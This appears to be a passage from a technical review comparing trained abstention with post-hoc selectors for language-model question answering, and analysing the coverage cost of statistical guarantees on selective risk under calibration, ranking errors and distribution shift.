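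An earlier result seemed to favor training. Zhang, Diao and colleagues found that a version of R-Tuning that learned uncertainty and then filtered its answers did better than filtering directly by uncertainty at test time. To their surprise, the training also made the answers more accurate. That alone could have improved the results, so the comparison can't show that the model had become better at choosing what to withhold.

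### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If better answers explain the advantage, one could train the model only to answer correctly and leave abstention to a selector. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). The training reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. After training, a selector scores each answer using either semantic entropy or a logistic-regression probe of the model's internal state at the end of its response.

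The table compares TAPS with three methods of abstention training, using the same starting models and training data. It gives average selective risk at each trained method's coverage. TruthRL's row averages over three rewards for abstaining.

| Trained method | Its own risk | Starting model with probe | TAPS with probe | Starting model with semantic entropy | TAPS with semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
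| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% | 31.2% | 27.3% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 25.5% |

TAPS with the probe had a risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning, 9.4 lower than UCPO and 1.5 lower than TruthRL. On average, R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than even a selector on the untrained model. TruthRL was the strongest of the three, and selection did better than it only after accuracy training.

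TAPS's 1.5-point average reduction in risk relative to TruthRL comes entirely from one of the three models. TAPS won 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all nine on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering. TAPS's risk there was 5.05 points lower on average. On the other two models, TAPS won 8 of 18 comparisons, and its average risk was 0.30 points higher. The 27 comparisons also overlap heavily, because changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining barely changed its coverage, so they are weaker evidence than 27 independent comparisons would be. The results support the claim that TAPS is about as good as TruthRL on two models and better on one.

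Grading errors probably don't explain the result. The automatic judge agreed with people on 91% of 300 outputs, and in 25 of the 27 disagreements it gave no credit for a right answer. It did this about equally often for the starting models, the accuracy-trained models and TruthRL.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in all nine combinations, but it often weakened the model's own confidence signals, a side effect that matters for any selector. For Llama-3.1-8B, all three scores that need no labelled answers became much worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that post-training makes confident errors more common. The probe avoided this loss because the team refitted it to each trained model. Despite the weaker signals, the area under the risk-coverage curve fell in 28 of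 36 cases, so the gain in accuracy usually outweighed the poorer ranking. With semantic entropy at UCPO's coverage, however, average risk rose from 24.6% to 25.5%.

The team also combined the two approaches by adding a probe to TruthRL's answers for Qwen3-8B. The combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, while TAPS did better near TruthRL's own coverage. On TriviaQA the two curves largely overlapped. This suggests that abstention training may sometimes add something that a selector misses. But the combination can only lower TruthRL's coverage, because there is no answer to release when the model has said "I don't know".

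### A learned selector against reinforcement learning

Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on a larger model, Qwen3-14B. The selector was a second copy of the model with a small trained add-on. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and the selector learned from these 8,000 answers to judge each one "True" or "False". The baseline was the original model's P(True). The researchers calibrated both sets of scores on the same 500 additional questions.

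Both selectors chose from the same answers, so any difference in results comes only from how well each one separates correct answers from incorrect ones. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the learned selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%.

| Questions | Threshold | Baseline coverage | Baseline risk | Learned selector coverage | Learned selector risk |
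|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 40.9% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

In the first row, the selector reduced risk by almost a third at about the same coverage. Nearly all the extra coverage came at 0.85, where the baseline released only two of 2,000 answers. AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.852. The extra labels alone don't explain the improvement, because a control that used the same 8,000 labels only to rescale the original score did no better than the baseline.

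This result also supports part of the view that abstention can be taught. The selector is a trained language model, and training made it better at recognizing errors. It didn't have to learn to answer or to apply a threshold at the same time.

The reinforcement-learning half of the study tested four versions, each with three random seeds. The versions differed in whether they compared sampled responses in groups of four or eight, trained each question at one threshold or three, and tied the penalty to the stated threshold or kept it fixed. On Chow's scoring, larger groups added 0.008 per question, using all three thresholds added 0.010, and tying the penalty to the threshold added 0.036, but all three intervals included zero. Tying the penalty to the threshold raised the score by 0.051 and 0.075 with two of the seeds and lowered it by 0.019 with the third.

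The version with groups of eight and one threshold per question had almost the same average coverage as the learned selector, 31.0%, but 25.7% of its answers were wrong, compared with 14.5% of the selector's. The comparison is imperfect because the selector spread its coverage very differently over the two thresholds and trained on about four times as many questions. On a panel of 200 TriviaQA questions, the selector's coverage fell from 45.7% at a threshold of 0.60 to 1.3% at 0.95, and it beat always abstaining at all six thresholds tested. At thresholds of 0.75 and above, all four reinforcement-learning versions did worse than always abstaining.

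On NQ-Open, drawn from Natural Questions, the learned selector beat the baseline on average but still scored −0.012 per question, worse than always abstaining. It was calibrated on TriviaQA, so its threshold may have been wrong for NQ-Open, but moving it would have helped little because even among the 4.3% of answers it scored highest, 33.8% were wrong. Releasing only those answers would barely have beaten abstaining at t = 0.65.

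Grading errors complicate that conclusion. A reviewer checked a sample of answers and found that 40 of the 62 marked wrong were right. The auditors chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so this isn't the error rate for the whole test. The reviewer also saw the reference answers and labels that ChatGPT had proposed. Correcting the audited answers barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA, from 0.0183 to 0.0180. On NQ-Open, its score rose to −0.004, with an interval that included zero. Most answers remained unchecked, so it's unclear whether the selector does worse than silence there.

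### Difficulty or self-knowledge

A model could also learn to abstain on questions that are hard for any model, without learning anything about its own mistakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its recalibrated P(True) exceeded a threshold in the prompt. A control learned from a different model's labels instead. The model trained on its own labels chose which questions to answer no better than the control, so it had probably learned which questions are difficult in general. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, however, the model's own labels worked better than another model's.

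The learned behaviour was also fragile. OLMo answered 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%. It had been trained only on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and it answered fewer questions at 0.3 (17%) than at 0.5 (31%), even though a lower threshold should lead to more answers. Training on four thresholds corrected this, and the model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, but the brevity instruction still undid the abstention.

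A threshold applied outside the model can't fail in that way, but it can fail when the questions differ from those used to calibrate it. Across twelve versions of four small open models, Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75. The system answered 29% of the questions and did worse than always abstaining. Calibrating on PopQA and moving to TriviaQA made the system too cautious, which was less harmful. Terven and colleagues' selector had the same problem on NQ-Open, so an external threshold needs labels for the kind of questions users will ask.

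Moon also compared P(True) with the models' own decisions when the prompt allowed only an answer or "I abstain". At matched coverage, the answers selected by P(True) were 2 to 4 points more accurate, but every interval for the difference included zero. The models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions in this format, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

### The case for training

These comparisons may underestimate the benefit of training. Terven and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs each took only about two hours on one machine. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used longer runs, but only with short factual questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters. We can't infer much from either study about a leading model trained at full scale.

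A model trained to abstain also needs less compute to use, since it answers or abstains in a single generation. P(True) takes a second pass for every answer, and semantic entropy took ten more samples. A probe adds almost no compute per question, but it requires labelled answers and access to the model's internal states, which users of a commercial model don't usually have.

The complaint that a trained model is stuck at one coverage is now out of date. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained single models that respond to a threshold in the prompt. They stopped dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group, the step that had hidden the size of the penalty, and they changed the reward's scale during training. For a threshold t, a right answer earns

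(1 − t)^b,

and a wrong one loses

t(1 − t)^(b − 1).

Chow's rule holds for every value of b, because b only rescales the scores. At b = 0, a right answer earns the same amount at every threshold, and a wrong answer at t = 0.9 loses nine times that amount. This gives a strong signal but makes training unstable. At b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong answer loses t, so no penalty exceeds 1. The team raised b gradually from 0 to 1.

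When they kept b at 1 throughout, the model abstained about equally often at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Terven and colleagues used the same reward, which may be one reason their models ignored the threshold.

With the gradual schedule, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate rose from about 19% at t = 0.1 to 49% at t = 0.9, averaged over eight tests, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. The shortfall came mainly from tests where the model could answer few questions correctly. On SimpleQA-Verified, a larger 30-billion-parameter model could answer only 8% of the questions correctly, and averaged over all thresholds, it scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

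He and colleagues also compared the larger model with one trained to state its confidence, applying an external threshold to the stated values. The two risk-coverage curves were about equal. The model that followed the threshold itself could reach lower coverage, partly because the other model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1. Training the model to follow the threshold gave the operator finer control but did not make the model noticeably better at distinguishing its errors. This is broadly what the comparison between TruthRL and semantic entropy would suggest.

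The most favorable results for training come from mathematics. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty for wrong answers, with 1 point for a right answer and none for abstaining. On hard competition problems from the MATH dataset, the copy trained without a penalty got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell to 6.25% and right answers fell only to 87.6%. That is a loss of about one right answer for every five errors removed, whereas random abstention would have lost nearly eight right answers for each error removed.

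A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers further, to 2.75%, but also reduced right answers to about 63%. The model lost about seven right answers for each additional error it avoided, which is still worthwhile when an error counts as much as ten right answers. The penalty worked much better here than it did for TruthRL on factual questions. The training algorithm may be part of the reason, since Mohamadi and colleagues used a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, at least in their experiments on logic puzzles. Abstention may also be easier in mathematics, because a model can detect that a derivation has gone wrong but has no similar sign that a memory is false.

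Whenever errors carried a penalty, their specialists also scored higher than a model that abstained when its stated confidence fell below a threshold. But the systems weren't compared at the same coverage, so the higher scores could reflect better answers or a more suitable coverage, as well as better judgement about which questions to answer. A test at matched coverage, with a probe fitted to the model trained without a penalty, would show how much of the improvement came from learning when to abstain.

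## How much coverage a guarantee costs when the threshold is inexact

A system that must keep its selective risk below a target can lose coverage because the model gets too many questions wrong, because the score ranks some wrong answers above right ones, or because the operator has a limited number of labelled questions for setting the threshold. A better score can reduce the loss from ranking, and more labels can reduce the loss from estimating the threshold, but only better answers can reduce the loss from a high error rate.

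### The abstention floor

Suppose a model would be wrong on a share μ of all questions, and the system answers a share c of them. If at most a share α of the released answers may be wrong, those answers contain at most αc of the errors. The withheld answers can contain at most 1 − c, which happens when every one of them is wrong. Together they must account for all the model's errors:

μ ≤ αc + (1 − c).

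Rearranging gives a minimum for the abstention rate:

1 − c ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

A model that gets 360 of 900 questions wrong must decline at least 300 questions to bring the error rate among its answers down to 10%. If all 300 would have been wrong, 60 errors remain among 600 answers, or exactly 10%. No method can decline fewer with the same answers, even one that identifies every wrong answer. A 10% limit on the unconditional error rate, which counts errors as a share of all 900 questions, requires declining at least 270. That is μ − α of the questions, where μ is the model's original error rate (40%) and α is the limit (10%).

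Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculated this floor for five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the models got 44.1% of TriviaQA questions and 80.4% of NQ-Open questions wrong. To meet a 10% error target, a system with these error rates must therefore decline at least 37.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 78.2% of the NQ-Open questions.

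The floor is lower for larger models because they make fewer errors. On TriviaQA, it fell from 50.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 18.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version, but on NQ-Open it fell only from 82.2% to 66.7%. More lenient grading also lowers the floor. Kotte counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference exactly, which made Qwen2.5-7B wrong on 45% of TriviaQA questions and put its floor at 38.9%. Under Dong and Shinnou's more lenient grading, the same model's floor would be only 2.8%.

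### The cost of imperfect ranking

A system can meet its error target with the fewest possible abstentions only if its score ranks enough of the wrong answers below all the right ones. If the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones and the base error rate is above the target, the answers released at any threshold are wrong too often, so the system has to abstain on everything.

Even a score that equals p on every question leads to far more abstention than the floor. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of all answers are wrong, and the floor at a 10% target is 44%, which would allow 56% coverage. But the threshold must be 0.80, as in the earlier example, so the system answers only 20% of the questions. The other 36 points of coverage are lost because the score gives only the chance that each answer is right. This ideal score has an AUROC of 0.83, about the same as the best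 score in Kotte's tests on factual questions. That best score, the share of ten samples that matched the model's main answer, had an AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.81 on NQ-Open. Scores based on token probabilities reached only about 0.6.

Noise in the score reduces coverage more. Under the noisy-confidence model with σ = 0.1, the best threshold for a 10% target gives 14% coverage instead of 20%. With σ = 0.2, coverage falls to 3%.

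Kotte tested whether combining several scores improves the ranking. A weighted combination, fitted on separate data, raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average compared with the individual scores, and it never certified a case that no single score could certify.

### The cost of estimating the threshold

So far the operator has known the selective risk at every threshold. In practice they observe the error rate on a calibration set and must allow for the chance that the sample was unusually easy. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple allowance. In the two-sided form that Kotte uses, it is

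√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of calibration answers that pass the threshold. With 1,000 such answers and δ = 0.1, the allowance is 0.039. To certify a 10% target, the observed risk must then be no higher than 6.1%. If p is spread evenly and the score equals p, that requires a threshold of about 0.88 and leaves about 12% coverage.

The exact binomial bound, which Salem and colleagues use, is tighter. It uses the same probability as the tests in Learn then Test. With 1,000 released answers, it allows 87 errors, so the threshold can be about 0.83. The table shows each method's coverage at a 10% target, for a single threshold chosen in advance.

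| Knowledge of the threshold | Score equal to p | Score with noise (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Exact binomial bound, 1,000 released answers | 17.4% | 10.3% |
| Hoeffding bound, 1,000 released answers | 12.3% | 3.7% |

Estimating the threshold reduces coverage more when the score ranks answers poorly. Moving from a known threshold to the Hoeffding bound removes about two fifths of the coverage when the score is exact, and almost three quarters when it is noisy.

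The number of labels needed is higher than these figures suggest, because only released answers count towards n. At 12.3% coverage, it takes more than 8,000 labelled questions to obtain 1,000 released answers. An operator with 1,000 labelled questions in total could not expect the Hoeffding bound to certify a 10% error rate at any threshold, even with the exact score. That would take about 5,000 labelled questions, whereas the exact binomial bound could do it with 1,000. The 120 most confident answers would contain about seven errors, and if the true error rate were 10%, a sample of 120 would have seven or fewer errors only 8% of the time. Because 8% is below δ = 0.1, this is enough to certify a 10% error rate at 12% coverage.

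The failure probability also matters more when coverage is low. Wang and colleagues show that if certification fails with probability δ, the error rate averaged over all deployments can be as high as

α + (1 − α)δ/coverage.

With α = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and 12% coverage, the limit is 85%, which is too high to offer much protection. This worst case is extreme, since it requires large numbers of wrong answers to be released every time certification fails. An operator who wants to rule it out can choose a smaller δ. At δ = 0.001 the limit falls to 10.8%, but coverage under the exact binomial bound with 1,000 released answers also falls, from 17.4% to about 14%.

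### Four bounds and 716 configurations

The difference between bounds is clearest when the calibration answers contain no errors at all. The two-sided Hoeffding bound then needs 150 answers to certify 10% at δ = 0.1, while the exact binomial needs 22. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible variation, which occurs when half the answers are wrong. Error rates near 10% vary much less from sample to sample. (Using the one-sided form, which is all that an upper limit requires, would reduce 150 to 116.)

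Kotte compared the Hoeffding bound with two alternatives that adapt to the data. The empirical Bernstein bound estimates how much the errors vary and adds a correction for the uncertainty in that estimate. The other bound treats certification as a series of bets, in which the tester starts with one unit of money and bets that each calibration answer is right. The threshold passes if the money reaches ten units. At a 10% target error rate, the largest permitted bet multiplies the money by 1.05 after a right answer and by 0.55 after a wrong one. If the true error rate is 10% or more, the money can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches ten units is at most one in ten.

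The comparison covered six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets. The tasks were answering factual and multiple-choice questions, finding names in text and extracting data into JSON. Combining these models and datasets with up to six scores and targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% gave 716 configurations. An appendix adds the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which combines two tighter inequalities and also works for tasks with partial credit.

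| Bound | Answers needed to certify 10% with no errors | Configurations certified |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, two-sided | 150 | 51 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 71 | 72 |
| Betting | 49 | 80 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 22 | 94 |

The choice of bound mattered most, proportionally, when labels were scarce. With 10% of the data used for calibration, the betting bound certified 4.2% of configurations and the Hoeffding bound 1.1%. With 70%, the figures were 11.9% and 7.5%.

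The tighter bounds were still conservative. Over five random splits, the Hoeffding–Bentkus certificates failed on the test data in 6 of 479 cases, although δ allowed a failure rate of one in ten. Each of the other three bounds failed once. At targets of 25% and above, Hoeffding sometimes certified more than Bernstein, because Bernstein's correction is large for small samples. Using Hoeffding–Bentkus avoids having to choose between the two, since it certifies every threshold that the two-sided Hoeffding bound certifies.

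JSON extraction, an easy task, accounted for 72 of the 80 configurations that betting certified. The models' average error there was only 3.3%, so they needed to abstain little or not at all. Betting certified two of the 160 question-answering configurations, both on TriviaQA and both at targets above 10%.

The abstention floor can't explain these failures on its own, although Kotte attributes them to it. On TriviaQA, the floor would allow 62% coverage at a 10% target. The rest of the loss must come from ranking and estimation, and some of it comes from the order of the tests. The procedure starts at the strictest threshold that releases at least 20 calibration answers, moves to lower thresholds, and stops at the first one that fails. But at a 10% target, no threshold can pass the Hoeffding bound with fewer than 150 answers, so if the first threshold releases 20 to 149, the search ends there,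 however accurate the answers are. An operator could avoid this by deciding in advance to start at a threshold that releases several hundred answers.

### Questions near the threshold

How much coverage a small error in the threshold costs depends on how many questions have p close to t. Statisticians express this as a margin condition:

P(|p − t| ≤ h) ≤ C·h^ρ for every distance h.

A larger ρ means that questions become rarer more quickly as p approaches the threshold. If p is spread evenly, the share of questions within h of the threshold is 2h, so C = 2 and ρ = 1, and 10% of questions lie within 0.05 of the threshold. With C = 2 and ρ = 2, at most 0.5% do.

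If the threshold is off by h, coverage changes by at most C·h^ρ. Under Chow's rule, each affected question loses at most h, so the average loss over all questions is at most C·h^(1+ρ). Coverage can therefore change a lot while the average loss changes little. For example, suppose the right threshold is 0.80 and 30% of all questions have p between 0.79 and 0.81. Moving the threshold by 0.01 could change coverage by up to 30 points, but the average loss would be at most 0.003.

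Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, used this condition to study a system that may abstain on at most a fixed share of cases. The operator sets that share, so the system has to estimate the threshold that produces it. They proved that the extra error, compared with a system that knows p, is at most

5a + 4C(5b)^(1+ρ).

Here b is the largest error in the estimates of p, and a is an allowance for measuring the abstention rate on m unlabelled questions. Halving b cuts the second term to a quarter when ρ = 1 and to a sixteenth when ρ = 3. The margin condition doesn't reduce a, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m. Unlabelled questions are usually easy to collect, so a large m is a modest burden when the limit is on abstention. A limit on the error rate requires labelled questions instead.

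When very few questions lie near the threshold and the system finds the threshold by matching an abstention rate, a small error in the measured rate can correspond to a large error in the threshold. For one of their algorithms, Shekhar and colleagues therefore also make an assumption they call detectability, which requires a minimum number of questions near the threshold.

*Active Learning for Binary Classification with Abstention* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) describes a system that chooses which cases to have labelled. The system keeps upper and lower limits on the chance of each label in every region of the input space, and it requests labels only where a threshold still lies between those limits. This concentrates the labelling on cases where the decision is in doubt. These labels help estimate p, but an operator would still need a random sample to certify the error rate with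 the bounds above.

The margin condition limits the damage from a slightly wrong threshold, but it doesn't limit the coverage that a statistical allowance costs. Raising the threshold from t removes answers that are wrong with probability 1 − t. If the released answers have selective risk r, lowering that risk by one percentage point costs about

c/((1 − t) − r)

points of coverage. In the evenly spread example, this is 0.2/(0.2 − 0.1), or two points. If the least confident released answers were wrong 12% of the time, and all released answers 10% of the time on average, the cost would be ten points. The number of questions near the threshold doesn't enter this formula. What matters is how much worse the least confident released answers are than the rest, so a flat risk-coverage curve makes any allowance expensive. The condition also doesn't rule out confident errors, because it describes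 the true p and not the score.

### Learning the answers and the threshold together

The calculations above take the model's answers as given. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) studies a learner that must use the same n examples to learn both what to answer and where to abstain. Each question has two possible answers. With Chow's scoring rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention loses 1 point relative to a perfect score, and an error loses K = 1/(1 − t) points. The gain from abstention is the factor by which it lowers the smallest worst-case loss a learner can achieve.

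Abstention gives no gain when t is at most 1/2. A learner could replace every abstention with a coin toss, which is wrong half the time and has an average loss of K/2. For such t, K is at most 2, so the coin toss loses no more than abstaining. Above 1/2, the same replacement raises the total loss by a factor of at most K/2, so abstention can reduce the loss by at most that factor. The limit is 2 at t = 0.75 and 5 at t = 0.9.

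How much of this gain a learner can get depends on the class of rules that might generate the answers. A threshold function answers "yes" above some unknown number and "no" below it. After n examples, the learner is unsure only between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". If each of n + 1 cases were hidden in turn, at most two would fall in that gap, so a new case falls there with probability at most 2/(n + 1). By abstaining there, the learner avoids all errors, whatever the penalty. Without abstention, its loss would grow with K, so the gain is proportional to K.

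For intervals, the answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" everywhere else. If every example so far was a "no", a short interval could still lie around almost any new case, so a learner that must never be wrong would have to abstain very often. If errors are allowed, "no" is a reliable default with rare exceptions. In the hardest case, "no" is right with probability t, so answering and abstaining have the same expected loss. Once the number of examples is large compared with K, abstention improves the result by no more than a constant factor, even for very large penalties.

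Jiang also considers yes-or-no facts that give no information about one another. At thresholds above 1/2, the gain is exactly K/2 for any number of examples. The learner answers questions about facts it has seen and abstains on the rest. This is the most favorable case for abstention because the learner can tell exactly which facts are new to it. A false association is closer to the interval case, since an exception to a familiar pattern may look like any other instance of it.

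These theorems assume that every example has a correct label and that the answers exactly follow one rule in the class. Training text for language models satisfies neither assumption. Open-ended questions also have many possible answers, so a blind guess is right much less than half the time. Abstaining can therefore help even at thresholds below 1/2.

A strict guarantee can be far more expensive than one that tolerates a few errors. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, describes a learner that, like El-Yaniv and Wiener's, answers only when all the remaining candidate rules agree. Each abstention reveals an answer that eliminates at least one rule. With a million rules, it might abstain 999,999 times. An algorithm from 2010 allows k mistakes and abstains at most

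(k + 1) × (number of rules)^(1/(k + 1))

times. That is 2,000 abstentions if it may make one mistake and 300 if it may make two. The comparison favors the second learner somewhat, because it learns the correct answer to every question, whereas the first learns it only after abstaining.

### When the questions change

All the bounds above assume that future questions come from the same source as the calibration set. Salem and colleagues found that when the mix of question groups changed between calibration and testing, a single threshold exceeded its risk target in up to 47% of trials, although δ was 5%.

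Kotte tested larger changes by calibrating on one dataset and applying the threshold to another. Some transfers went from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, and others from finding names in news articles to finding them in social media posts or Wikipedia. Fourteen of the 16 transfers violated the 10% target. In all four transfers to NQ-Open, between 39% and 56% of the released answers were wrong. The two transfers that met the target did so by releasing almost nothing.

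An operator might instead correct the threshold as results arrive. Kotte tried this with adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold slightly after each question, and again 14 of 16 transfers violated the target. This is weak evidence against online correction, because the published formula moves the threshold the wrong way. The system answers when its score is above the threshold, but the formula lowers the threshold after a wrong answer, which makes the system less cautious. Consistent with this, the system abstained on 10% of cases or fewer in eight of the 16 runs, although the floor was at least 33% in every run.

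With the direction corrected, the method would steer the unconditional error rate, rather than selective risk, towards the target. It would also be limited by which questions get feedback. If people check only the answers that the system releases, the method gets no feedback on the questions the system declines. The system would then have to answer some of those questions, possibly wrongly, to test whether a group of them has become safe to answer. When the system hands declined questions to an expert, labels arrive for those questions instead, and errors among the released answers can go unnoticed.

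Kotte also offers a proof that feedback on released answers alone can't support a guarantee if the questions can change arbitrarily. In the proof, an adversary makes the first released answer wrong, so the error rate is immediately 100%. But labels on declined questions wouldn't prevent this, since nobody knows whether an answer is right before the system releases it. The proof therefore shows that no system can guarantee its observed error rate from the first answer onwards, whatever feedback it receives.

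For each possible threshold, an anytime-valid monitor keeps an upper limit on the average risk of all past questions that scored above that threshold, including those the system declined. With probability 1 − δ, the limit for a given threshold holds at every moment, so the operator can check it after each question without weakening the guarantee. The monitor releases an answer only if its score is above a threshold whose limit is at or below the target risk.

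On the same 16 transfers, the monitor never violated the 10% target, because it withheld every answer. It was more useful on easier tasks. For one Qwen model extracting JSON, it released 388 of 600 outputs, all correct. By Kotte's formula, the monitor needs 212 error-free results before it can certify the 10% target at a single threshold, the same number it withheld here. A fixed calibration set would need 22 error-free results with the exact binomial bound.

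The monitor can also react slowly, because its limit applies to an average over the past. If a threshold had a record of 1,000 right answers and every later answer was wrong, the system would release about 60 wrong answers before the limit passed 10%. A shorter record would let the monitor react sooner but would provide less evidence to justify releasing any answer. Keeping the record also requires a label for every question, even those the system doesn't answer.
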